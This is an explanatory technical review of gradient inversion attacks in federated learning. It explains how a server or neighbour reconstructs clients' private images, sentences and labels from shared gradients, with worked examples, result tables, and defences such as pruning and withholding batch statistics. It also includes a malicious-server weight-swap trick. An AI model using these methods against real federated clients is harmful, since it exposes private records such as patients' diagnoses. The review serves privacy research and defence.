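The server also needs real images similar to the clients' data. Wang and colleagues used the test set that a server might hold to evaluate the joint model, but a server that coordinates hospitals may have no such images. These images also teach the generator what a realistic picture looks like, so some of the quality of the generated images comes from them and not from the victim. Pretrained generators have the same problem. *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) adds that the method works only when the data are mostly similar across clients and the updates are unencrypted, so secure aggregation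 would prevent it.

Using generators, attackers could obtain recognisable images from convolutional networks, but they could no longer recover an exact record. A generator produces a different image for each list of random numbers, and its training does not require any of these images to match one of a client's photographs.

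## Reconstruction by gradient matching

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) aims to recover a client's training record from its gradient. Its attack, called gradient matching, starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces the same gradient as the record. The server in mGAN-AI had already searched for images that reproduce a client's update, but only to train a discriminator. Gradient matching needs neither a generator nor auxiliary images. It also doesn't need a fully connected first layer, because the attacker can compute a gradient for any kind of network.

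The attacker needs one client's gradient from one training step, as under FedSGD, and the weights at which the client computed it. The server has both. In systems without a server, where machines send gradients directly to one another, any neighbour of the client also has both.

### The search

Let $F$ be the network, $W$ its weights, $\ell$ the loss and $\nabla W$ the observed gradient. The search has four steps:

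1. Draw a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ at random from a normal distribution.
2. Compute their gradient as a client would, $\nabla W' = \partial \ell(F(x';W),\,y')/\partial W$.
3. Measure the squared distance to the observed gradient, $D = \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W\rVert^2$.
4. Change $x'$ and $y'$ so that $D$ falls, and return to step 2.

Gradient matching keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the dummy data, the reverse of ordinary training. A class label is discrete, so the search can't adjust it gradually. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave the dummy label one number per class and turned these into positive numbers that add up to 1 with the softmax function, which classifiers also use to produce probabilities.

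Step 4 requires the derivative of $D$ with respect to the dummy input. Since $D$ contains the dummy gradient, which is already a derivative of the loss, its own derivative contains second derivatives:

$$\nabla_{x'} D = 2\,J\,(\nabla W' - \nabla W), \qquad J = \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x'\,\partial W}$$

The matrix $J$ has a row for every input value and a column for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes with one input value. For the small MNIST network with 1,024 inputs and 140,106 parameters, $J$ would have 143 million entries. The attacker doesn't have to compute $J$ in full, because software can compute its product with a vector directly. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradient evaluations, according to Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*.

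Zhu and colleagues chose each step with L-BFGS, a curvature-estimating optimiser also used in mGAN-AI. They set a history of up to 100 steps and allowed 1,200 iterations for images and 100 for text.

### An example with one input

Take a model that predicts $wx + b$ and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx+b-y)^2$. With $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ the prediction is $x$ itself, and the error is $x - y$. The gradient of $w$ is the error times $x$, and the gradient of $b$ is the error. A client with the record $x = 2$, $y = 1$ therefore sends the gradients 2 and 1, and the attacker minimises

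$$D = \big(x'(x'-y') - 2\big)^2 + \big((x'-y') - 1\big)^2$$

Suppose the search starts at $x' = 1$, $y' = 0$. The dummy gradients are 1 and 1, so $D = 1$. The derivative of $D$ is −4 with respect to $x'$ and 2 with respect to $y'$. A step of 0.1 against these derivatives leads to $x' = 1.4$, $y' = -0.2$, where $D$ is only 0.42:

| | $x'$ | $y'$ | Gradients | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
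| First step, size 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 2.24, 1.6 | 0.42 |
| Second step, size 0.1 | 1.14 | −0.01 | 1.31, 1.15 | 0.51 |
| Second step, size 0.05 instead | 1.27 | −0.11 | 1.74, 1.37 | 0.21 |
| The client's record | 2 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

A second step of the same size overshoots and raises $D$ again, while half that size lowers it. An optimiser that estimates curvature can adapt to this. The dummy label first moves away from the true value, 1, so a smaller distance between gradients does not guarantee that every part of the guess has improved. But only the client's record gives a distance of exactly zero, so a search that gets there has found it. (In this tiny model, dividing one gradient by the other, 2/1, would have given the input at once.)

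If the model already fits the record perfectly, the gradients alone don't identify the record. For $x = 2$, $y = 2$, the error and both gradients are zero, so every dummy record with $y' = x'$ matches them. An attacker who knew the label could still recover this record, because only an input of 2 gives a prediction of 2. With several input features, knowing the label isn't enough, because many inputs have the same weighted sum. Geiping and colleagues made the same point about large networks: if the loss gradient is zero for several inputs, an attacker can't use the gradients to distinguish them. They added that stochastic training and a limited number of epochs rarely bring an image's gradient to exactly zero.

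Between these extremes, the quality of the result depends on $J$. Suppose the attacker knows that the label is 1 but observes 2.1 instead of 2 for the gradient of $w$, perhaps because of noise. At the true record, the two gradients change by 3 and 1 for each unit of change in $x$, so $J = (3, 1)$. Zhang and colleagues showed that a small error $\delta$ in the gradient moves the recovered input by about $(JJ^\top)^{-1}J\delta$, which here is 3 × 0.1 / 10, or 0.03. In deep networks, there are usually many directions in which changing the image hardly affects the gradient, so small errors in the gradient can cause large errors in the image. The formula also assumes that the search always finds the one matching record, which may not happen in a deep network.

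### Several records in a batch

When the gradient is an average over a batch, the attacker needs one dummy record for each real one. For a batch of two records, the one-input model gives only two equations for four unknowns, so the attacker can't determine the records from the gradient. For example, the pair (2, 1) and (0, 1) has the same average gradients, 1 and 0, as the pair (3, 1) and (2, 4). A large network produces far more gradient entries than a small batch has pixels, so it need not have this shortage of equations.

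Another ambiguity remains at any size, because the averaged gradient doesn't depend on the order of the records. For a batch of eight, 40,320 orderings of the dummy records match equally well. Zhu and colleagues found that adjusting the whole batch at once converged too slowly, and suspected that the many equivalent solutions made it hard for the optimiser to settle on a direction. They therefore adjusted each dummy record in turn, keeping the others fixed. The search then converged quickly and stably, though larger batches took more iterations. The recovered images had more stray pixels than those recovered from a batch of one, and sometimes came out in a different order from the originals.

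### Images and sentences

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets: MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 and Labeled Faces in the Wild. It recovered single images with only a few wrong pixels. Digits on a plain background were easiest to recover, and faces took more iterations.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, gradient matching had a mean squared error below 0.03 on all four datasets, against more than 0.2 for an earlier attack that uses a generative network and receives the class label. The generator produced good MNIST digits and a recognisable 9 in the style of a house number, though not the client's 9, and it failed on faces and on CIFAR-100. The gap in error partly reflects different aims, because the generative attack was not designed to reproduce individual pixels. Its error above 0.2 means that it hardly did so, since a plain mid-grey image has an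 error of at most 0.25 against any picture.

A mean squared error of 0.03 is not a strict standard, since it corresponds to a PSNR of about 15 decibels, slightly below the 16 at which some researchers count an image as leaked. But it is only an upper limit, and the actual error can be much lower. When Geiping and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a small convolutional network with random weights and up to 16 fresh starts per image, the average PSNR was 46 decibels, close to a perfect copy. The same attack did much worse on trained networks.

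For text, Deep Leakage from Gradients used BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, in this case 15 per cent of each sentence. Because words are discrete, the attack adjusted their embeddings, the vectors that represent them, and then replaced each vector with the word whose embedding was closest. It started from random words and tried to recover three announcements from a conference website. After 20 iterations, one sentence still contained "core machine denver softly" where the original had "core machine learning topics". After 30 iterations, all three were nearly complete, with small errors in how words were split.

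The embedding gradient by itself gives an unordered set of words, so recovering whole sentences was a considerable advance. But three short sentences are too few to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

### The conditions behind the results

Before attacking the image networks, Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the sigmoid and removed strides, which make a convolutional filter skip positions. They gave the need for second derivatives as the reason for both changes.

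The reason is sound for ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The search is sensitive to such jumps because $D$ already contains first derivatives. Geiping and colleagues pointed out that L-BFGS in effect approximates third derivatives of the network, which are discontinuous with ReLU. The explanation doesn't cover strides, since a convolution with strides is still a weighted sum. Removing strides probably helped because it keeps the layers larger, so less of the image is lost on the way through the network.

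All the experiments also used random weights. The algorithm does not require a trained or an untrained model, so Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack could happen at any time during training. They did not test it on a trained model, whose gradients are smaller.

It is less clear which network they attacked. The paper names ResNet-56, a residual network with 56 layers, but Geiping and colleagues credited it with results for a 4-layer convolutional network with a large fully connected layer, and wrote that for deeper networks it provided "no tangible results". *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) supports their reading, since it reports copying the original settings and using LeNet, a small convolutional network, for every experiment. The published pictures are therefore safer evidence about small networks than about deep ones. The large fully connected layer also makes the task easier,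 because the layer's input can be computed exactly from its gradient.

Even under these conditions, the attack worked only for batches of up to eight records and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. Zhu and colleagues suggested defending against it by using larger batches and higher-resolution images, adding noise to the gradients, or pruning them.

### Reading the label from a sign

Zhao and colleagues ran the search for the label 1,000 times on each of three datasets and found that it often returned the wrong class. They showed that the attacker can instead calculate the label directly from the last layer's gradient.

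Suppose a model with three classes gives a record the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and the true class is the second. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is the factor $p - y$ from the earlier formula for the final layer's gradient:

$$(0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.7) - (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.1,\ -0.8,\ 0.7)$$

Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so the true class always has a negative value and every other class a positive one. This holds even when the model's prediction is wrong, as it is in this example. If the last layer has a bias, the bias gradient consists of these three values. If not, each class still has a row of weight gradients, equal to its value times the layer's input $h$. For $h = (2, 0)$, the rows are (0.2, 0), (−1.6, 0) and (1.4, 0), and only the second contains a negative value.

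This works because ReLU and the sigmoid never produce negative outputs, so $h$ can't change the sign. With other activation functions it can, but the true class's row still points in the opposite direction to all the others, and Zhao and colleagues stated their general rule in those terms. The rule can't identify the true class in a two-class problem without a bias, because the two rows are opposites.

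| Dataset | Labels found by searching | Labels found from the sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 100% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 79.1% | 100% |

With the label fixed, the search only has to adjust the image. For one face image, it needed 90 iterations to reach a quality that had previously taken 200. Fixing the label also brought more reconstructions close to the original on all three datasets, at every threshold Zhao and colleagues tried.

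They claimed that the sign rule holds for any network at any stage of training. Wang and colleagues, who recovered labels by trying different scales for the last layer's input, found it slightly less reliable than claimed. With a 50-layer ResNet, the rule recovered 99.9 per cent of labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 95.6 per cent on a small set of flower photographs.

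The rule also requires a label that assigns the whole probability to one class. Many developers use label smoothing, which moves a little of that probability to the other classes so that the model doesn't become overconfident. Suppose the smoothed label is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and a well-trained model predicts (0.02, 0.96, 0.02). The differences are (−0.03, 0.06, −0.03), which are negative for the wrong classes and positive for the right one. Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, causes a similar problem. Both techniques therefore act as accidental defences against the sign rule, but not against the method of Wang and colleagues.

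### Labels in a batch

Zhao and colleagues' rule needs each record's gradient separately, because the signs can cancel when gradients are averaged over a batch. Suppose the batch contains the first record and a second one with probabilities (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) and the first class as its label. The second record's differences are (−0.9, 0.85, 0.05), and the average over the two records is (−0.4, 0.025, 0.375). The second class now has a positive value even though it is the first record's label.

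Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, reduced this problem by looking at individual weights. Suppose the input to the last layer is (2, 0) for the first record and (0, 3) for the second. The averaged weight gradients are then:

| Class | Gradients of the two weights | Sum | Smallest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, −1.35 | −1.25 | −1.35 |
| Second | −0.8, 1.275 | 0.475 | −0.8 |
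| Third | 0.7, 0.075 | 0.775 | 0.075 |

The sum for the second class is positive, but its first entry is clearly negative, because only the first record activates that input. Yin and colleagues take the smallest entry for each class and, for a batch of $K$ images, pick the $K$ classes with the lowest values. They compared this on ImageNet with the sign rule applied to the sums:

| Batch size | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
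|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels found from the sums | 100% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Labels found from the smallest entries | 100% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.1% |

The method assumes that no two images in a batch share a label, and the test batches contained no repeats. Yin and colleagues considered this realistic for a random batch much smaller than the number of classes, but in random batches of 48 images from 1,000 equally common classes, at least two images share a label about two-thirds of the time. A client whose photographs cover only a few subjects would have repeats in almost every batch.

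### Counting repeated labels

When labels repeat, the attacker needs the number of records in each class. Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, started from the averaged derivative for class $i$ in a batch of $B$ records:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} p_i(k) - \frac{\lambda_i}{B}$$

Here $p_i(k)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$ for record $k$, and $\lambda_i$ is the number of records with label $i$. Since probabilities are never negative, a negative $d_i$ means that class $i$ is present, however large the batch, but a positive $d_i$ can occur whether or not the class is present.

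An attacker who knows the average probability of each class can calculate how many records it has in the batch. An untrained model with ten classes assigns each class a probability of roughly 0.1. In a batch of 16, a class with eight records has $d_i$ = 0.1 − 8/16 = −0.4, and a class with none has 0.1. A class with one record has 0.0375, which is positive but still distinguishable from 0.1. In practice the attacker doesn't know the probabilities, because they depend on the private records. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) identifies this as the main obstacle to label recovery from batches.

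Wainakh and colleagues estimated the missing quantities instead. They modeled each class's summed gradient as its record count times a constant, plus an offset for records that the model mistakes for that class. An attacker with the model can estimate both from the gradients of dummy images, such as plain black or white ones, or more accurately from similar real data. The attack lists every class with a negative gradient, subtracts the effect of one record from each of those gradients, and then repeatedly adds the class with the lowest remaining value until the list is as long as the batch.

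On untrained networks, the version with real auxiliary data found more than 98 per cent of the labels on four datasets, for batches of up to 128 records. Without auxiliary data, accuracy ranged from 77 to 100 per cent. On one set of MNIST experiments, the simplest version took 54 seconds and the search by Zhu and colleagues took 17.4 hours, although that search recovers images as well as labels.

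Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, estimated the average probabilities by running random dummy data through the model. They found that a single wrong label in a batch made image reconstruction fail. Even with correct labels, the search returned a fusion of the images when every image in the batch had the same label.

*Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* describes another way to calculate the number of records in each class from the gradient. As *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) points out, all these methods give counts for the whole batch and don't link a label to a particular image. This hardly matters for gradient matching, because the attacker can assign the labels to the dummy records in any order.

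Encrypting only the last layer's gradient doesn't necessarily protect the labels. *GDBR* (2024) shows how an attacker can rebuild the missing gradient from those of other layers. For batches the calculation is approximate, since it assumes all records produce similar features and probabilities.

Labels alone can be sensitive. If hospitals train a model to recognise diseases, the labels are their patients' diagnoses, and an attacker who has them may not need the images.

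### Labels after many local steps

Under FedAvg, the model's probabilities change while the client trains, so a formula for a single gradient no longer fits exactly. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) accounts for this by measuring how the model confuses classes. The server runs a small set of its own labelled records through the model and computes the average probability the model assigns to each class on records of every other class.

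Suppose there are two classes, A and B. Records of class A give B a probability of 0.2 on average, and records of class B give A a probability of 0.4. If a client trains on ten records in one step, the bias gradient of class A should be about

$$\frac{0.4\,N_B - 0.2\,N_A}{10}, \qquad N_A + N_B = 10$$

An observed value of −0.02 then gives $N_A = 7$ and $N_B = 3$. With more classes there are more equations, and the server finds the counts that fit them best.

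With several local epochs, the server doesn't see the intermediate weights. Chen and Vikalo therefore guess the label counts, simulate how the confusion between classes would change from epoch to epoch, and compare the simulated end point with the client's actual final model. They then correct the guess, and five rounds of correction were enough. These are the shares of labels that four methods recovered from untrained ReLU networks after ten local epochs:

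| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wainakh and colleagues | 93.4% | 87.5% | 94.8% | 92.1% |
| Geng and colleagues | 64.4% | 86.6% | 92.9% | 72.3% |
| *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* | 99.7% | 71.7% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Chen and Vikalo | 100% | 94.6% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

The other methods did worse when each client's data covered fewer classes, which is the usual situation in federated learning. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, Wainakh and colleagues' method found 76.6 per cent of labels and Chen and Vikalo's found 96.1 per cent. On images of house numbers, after one local epoch, replacing ReLU with tanh, which can produce negative outputs, cut the accuracy of Wainakh and colleagues' method from 98.4 to 6.3 per cent. Chen and Vikalo's method, which doesn't use signs, still found every label.

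All four methods lost accuracy as the model improved, because the gradients shrank and estimation errors became relatively larger. Chen and Vikalo's method still recovered 80 per cent of labels when the model was 80 per cent accurate. It needs a small amount of labelled data from the same classes. Using five records per class instead of 100 reduced label recovery by at most 3.1 percentage points.

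Counting labels is harder when the server receives only the combined update of several clients. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tests this on a sketch classifier, using public sketches to estimate the typical gradient of each class. With one client, the attacker recovered seven of eight labels. With two or more, the attack assigned five classes the maximum allowed count and missed some classes that occurred several times. The model classifies most public sketches correctly, so their typical gradients are small, but a few sketches that it confidently misclassified dominated the clients' update. The attack therefore revealed which classes were present more reliably than how often they occurred.

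## Gradient matching on trained deep networks

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* reconstructed images almost perfectly from the gradients of a small network with random weights. In practice, the joint model is usually deeper, uses ReLU, and is no longer random after the first rounds. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues redesigned the search for matching inputs to work on such models, and many later attacks on images build on their version.

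### Matching the direction of the gradient

The original search uses L-BFGS to minimise the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the observed one. Neither L-BFGS nor the squared distance suits a trained ReLU network. L-BFGS works poorly with the jumps in ReLU's slope. Training also shrinks the gradients of images that the model handles well, so a dummy image can come close to the observed gradient in squared distance merely because its own gradient is tiny.

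Suppose the observed gradient of two weights is (0.02, 0.01), and the attacker compares two dummy images:

| Dummy gradient | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.03) | 0.0020 | 1 |
| (0.001, −0.002) | 0.0005 | 0 |

The squared distance favours the lower row by a factor of four, although that gradient is at right angles to the observed one. The upper gradient has exactly the right direction and is only too long. Geiping and colleagues argued that the length of a gradient mainly reflects how well the model already fits the image, while its direction carries information about the content, because it determines how a training step on the image would change the model's other predictions. They therefore minimise

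$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^n}\; 1-\frac{\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y),\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^*,y)\rangle}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^*,y)\rVert}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the dummy image with $n$ pixel values, $x^*$ is the client's image and $y$ is its label. The server never sees $x^*$ but has received its gradient. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. TV is the total-variation penalty that mGAN-AI also used to discourage noise, and α sets its strength. The attacker treats the label as known because it can usually be calculated from the last layer's gradient.

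The attack uses the Adam optimiser instead of L-BFGS and gives it only the sign of each pixel's derivative. The idea comes from work on adversarial examples, in which researchers alter an image within fixed limits to make a network misclassify it. Gradient matching is similar because it also adjusts pixels within a fixed range to change something that depends on the network's inner layers. Signs alone would move every pixel by the same amount, but Adam averages them over many steps, so a pixel can still settle on a precise value. The search runs for up to 24,000 iterations, during which the step size drops by a factor of ten three times.

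### Trained and untrained networks

Geiping and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They used the small sigmoid network from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and a 20-layer ResNet, each with random and with trained weights. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels:

| Network | Weights | Squared distance, L-BFGS | Cosine similarity, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network | Random | 46.25 | 18.00 |
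| Small sigmoid network | Trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet | Random | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet | Trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older method outperforms the new one only on the small random network, even though it was run from several starting points per image and the new one from a single point. On the trained ResNet it scores 6.90 decibels, hardly better than the 6.02 that a plain mid-grey image scores in the worst case.

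The new method's reconstructions from that network had a PSNR of 13.95 decibels, below the 16-decibel threshold for a leak, yet they looked better than those from the random ResNet, which scored 19.83. PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, so a clear object slightly out of place can score worse than a blurred one in the right place.

To find out which change mattered most, they removed one at a time on a trained 18-layer ResNet:

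| Version of the attack | Average PSNR |
|---|---|
| Complete | 20.12 |
| Without total variation | 19.96 |
| Squared distance instead of cosine similarity | 15.13 |
| L-BFGS instead of Adam | 5.13 |

Changing the optimiser made the largest difference, and cosine similarity added about five decibels. The test covered only ten images, so the statistical error is about one decibel, much larger than the gain from total variation. The complete attack scored six decibels higher in this test than on the trained 20-layer ResNet, so its success depends heavily on the network.

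### Photographs from a 152-layer network

They next attacked a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, one photograph at a time. They took every thousandth validation image instead of choosing favourable ones. The results varied widely. Two fish were clearly recognisable, while a photograph of a black swan yielded almost nothing usable.

The reconstructions drifted towards what is typical of each class. A capercaillie, a kind of grouse, had bluer feathers than in the photograph, and an owl had larger eyes. Object positions were also unreliable, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Geiping and colleagues attributed this to data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of each image and so makes it less sensitive to where an object is. On an 18-layer ResNet, they could not recover the lettering on an ambulance or the number of petals on a flower. These examples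 suggest that the attack reveals the subject of a photograph more reliably than its details.

The way a network pads the edges of an image also affects reconstruction. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which gives the filters a fixed reference point. The team tested a network with circular padding, in which the left edge continues at the right edge and the top at the bottom. Such a network responds in the same way wherever an object is, and the reconstruction showed the object in pieces and did not reveal its true position.

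Deeper networks offered almost no extra protection. As the number of channels rose from 16 to 128, the PSNR of the best reconstructions increased from 19 to almost 23 decibels. A wider network has a larger gradient, which gives the attacker more to match, but each attempt needs more computation and the results vary more between starts.

Very small gradients gave poorer images, even with a method that ignores the gradient's magnitude. A malicious server could enlarge the gradients by swapping two rows of weights in the last layer, which makes a well-trained model confidently predict the wrong class. This made reconstruction reliable in the examples tested, and a client would find the swap hard to notice.

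### Several local steps and larger batches

To attack a client that uses FedAvg, Geiping and colleagues simulated its local steps on the dummy images and compared the resulting change in the weights with the client's update. The attacker needs to know the learning rate and the number of steps, though if there are only a few steps, it could find the number by trying each possibility.

With one image and a learning rate of 0.0001, even 100 local steps did not make the reconstruction worse. The attack failed only at a rate of 0.1, which was too high for the model to learn. This is an easy case, because at a very low rate the weights hardly move and the client computes nearly the same gradient 100 times. They also tried several images, using CIFAR-10 and an untrained convolutional network:

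| Images | Batch size | Epochs | Local steps | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16.92 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 14.66 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 16.49 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 16.58 |

Holding more images protected the client, but training on them for five epochs instead of one did not. Splitting eight images into batches of two made the attack somewhat harder. No batch contained two images with the same label, which also helped the attacker. The network had random weights throughout, so the table gives little evidence about FedAvg late in training.

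In Geiping and colleagues' largest test, a client averaged the gradients of 100 CIFAR-100 images on a 32-layer ResNet. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the object is still easy to identify in the five best, which the paper displays. The researchers had expected averaging to damage all the images equally, but a few survived nearly intact, and which ones did depended partly on the reconstruction's random starting point. A large batch therefore lowers each image's risk of being reconstructed but does not eliminate it.

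### ImageNet batches from a 50-layer network

Yin and colleagues extended gradient matching to batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs, each 224 × 224 pixels, on a 50-layer ResNet. Their attack, GradInversion, first recovers the labels from the smallest entries of the last layer's gradient. It then searches for the images using two further sources of guidance.

One comes from batch normalisation, a technique in most deep convolutional networks. At each such layer, the network subtracts the batch's mean from every feature and divides by the square root of its variance. Some systems have clients send these means and variances along with the gradient, so that the joint model has up-to-date values for making predictions. GradInversion penalises a dummy batch $\hat{x}$ whose statistics differ from them:

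$$R_{\text{BN}}(\hat{x})=\sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat{x})-\mu_l\rVert_2+\sum_l\lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x})-\sigma_l^2\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the reported means and variances at layer $l$. They can reveal a lot about a small batch. If a feature has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 over two images, it must be 0 in one image and 1 in the other, although the statistics don't show which image has which value.

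The attack also uses agreement between several searches as guidance. Yin and colleagues ran eight at once, each from different random noise, and all of them produced similar objects in slightly different places. The attack therefore aligns the eight candidates with their average, computes a new average from the aligned images, and penalises any candidate that differs greatly from it. Alignment begins after 5,000 of the 20,000 iterations and repeats every 100.

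They measured what each addition contributed on a batch of eight images, using PSNR and LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, which tracks human judgement better than comparing pixels does. A lower LPIPS means the images are more alike.

| Stage | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching only | 10.75 | 0.919 |
| With total variation, batch statistics and a penalty on large pixel values | 12.06 | 0.655 |
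| With agreement on a simple average | 12.26 | 0.578 |
| With agreement on an aligned average | 12.93 | 0.484 |

They also compared GradInversion with other methods on batches of eight:

| Method | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Leakage from Gradients* | 10.25 | 1.319 |
| DeepInversion, without the client's gradient | 10.13 | 0.728 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| GradInversion, statistics of the whole dataset | 11.24 | 0.633 |
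| GradInversion, statistics of the client's batch | 12.93 | 0.484 |

DeepInversion generates pictures of the right classes from the trained network alone, yet its LPIPS is slightly better than that of the attack by Geiping and colleagues. Part of a good LPIPS score therefore comes from looking realistic rather than from resembling the client's photograph. GradInversion's advantage also depends on the exact statistics of the client's batch. With only the whole dataset's statistics, its PSNR falls below that of Geiping and colleagues' attack, though its LPIPS remains better.

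To test whether a reconstruction identifies a particular photograph, Yin and colleagues searched the original dataset for the image most similar to it. At a batch size of 48, this search found the correct image about 28 per cent of the time. The rate nearly doubled for batches of the images with the largest gradients in their classes. The results at this batch size come from five batches (240 images), and the attack again had the batch's exact statistics. Within those limits, they show that even a reconstruction with a poor PSNR can identify the original photograph.

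The ResNet was an unusually favourable target. It had learned its features through self-supervised learning, and Yin and colleagues had then trained only its last layer to classify. PSNR fell from 12.93 to 11.77 with an ordinary trained ResNet of the same size, and to 10.73 with an 18-layer ResNet. They concluded that networks with better features leak more.

On their network, searching with squared distance matched the gradient more closely than searching with cosine similarity, even when they measured the match by cosine. Geiping and colleagues had found that cosine similarity gave better images, so the better choice probably depends on the network and the other penalties in the search.

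GradInversion's reconstructions also omitted a diver and a bird that were in the original photographs, and writing was visible but illegible. Faces had recognisable eyes and mouths, but in the wrong places. Yin and colleagues suspected that ImageNet contains too few faces for the network to learn how facial features are arranged, and warned that a face-recognition model might behave differently.

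### Without the batch statistics and labels

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the published code of Geiping and colleagues also gave the attacker the exact statistics of the private batch, which a server doesn't need to train a model. The code used these statistics to normalise the dummy images just as the client had normalised the real ones. The attacker also knew every label.

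Huang and colleagues then tested an attacker who sees only the running averages of the mean and variance over all the training data. Using these averages in place of the batch's own statistics gave poor images. A better attack normalises the dummy batch with its own mean and variance, and adds a penalty like GradInversion's to keep these close to the running averages. On 16 CIFAR-10 images this recovered much more, though some details were missing. On a single ImageNet photograph it produced nothing recognisable.

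They gave figures for the CIFAR-10 attack with the labels still known. These are LPIPS scores, averaged over 50 images and for the best-recovered one:

| Batch size | Exact statistics: average | Exact statistics: best | Unknown statistics: average | Unknown statistics: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The averages changed little because most images in these batches were already hard to recover. Reconstruction worsened more for the most exposed image, which matters most for privacy. Hiding the statistics weakens the attack on small images but does not stop it. The effect looks much stronger on large images, but the published evidence covers only a handful of them.

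When the attack had to search for images and labels together on a batch of 16, the reconstructions got worse. The label-recovery methods of the time failed when labels repeated within a batch, which is common with only ten classes. Later methods that count how often each label occurs have made repeated labels less of an obstacle.

The system's designer decides whether the server receives the statistics. Huang and colleagues recommended using batch normalisation but keeping each batch's statistics on the client, which other researchers had shown to be feasible. A model without batch normalisation layers has no equivalent protection, because it has no batch statistics to withhold.

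They also tested gradient pruning, the defence suggested in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, which had appeared to work when clients discarded 70 per cent of the gradient. Against the stronger attack with exact statistics, images were still recognisable when clients discarded 90 per cent. Stopping the attack required discarding about 99.9 per cent, which lowered the model's accuracy from 93.4 to 83.6 per cent. Each attack on a batch of small images takes only about a quarter of an hour on one graphics card, so computing time is not much of a deterrent either.

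### Searching among realistic images

An attacker who lacks the batch statistics can instead use a generator trained on public photographs. Several different images can produce nearly the same gradient, and most of them look like noise. The generator can exclude these because nearly everything it produces looks like a photograph. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2021) searches over the generator's input, a list of random numbers called the latent code, instead of over pixels. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this can reduce the search from 3,072 numbers to 100.

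If $G_w$ is the generator with weights $w$, $z$ is the latent code and $c$ measures the mismatch between an image's gradient and the client's, the attack first solves

$$\min_z\; c\big(G_w(z)\big)$$

Searching over $z$ soon finds a plausible image but then stops improving, because the generator can't produce every photograph exactly. The attack therefore fixes $z$ and adjusts the weights $w$, which lets the generator produce details it couldn't before. Changing the weights first would lose the benefit of the small search space.

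Jeon and colleagues tested the method, GIAS, on an untrained 18-layer ResNet with batches of four ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels:

| Search | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, as in Geiping and colleagues | 13.78 | 0.438 |
| Latent code only | 14.27 | 0.323 |
| Generator weights only | 14.70 | 0.512 |
| Latent code, then weights (GIAS) | 15.58 | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with exact batch statistics | 15.52 | 0.365 |
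| GIAS, with exact batch statistics | 16.31 | 0.286 |

The generator helped the attack about as much as the exact batch statistics did. An attacker can obtain it more easily, since it requires only photographs of the same general kind and no information about the batch. GIAS recovered images from batches of 32 about as well as the pixel search did from batches of four. Strong noise in the gradient removed most of the advantage.

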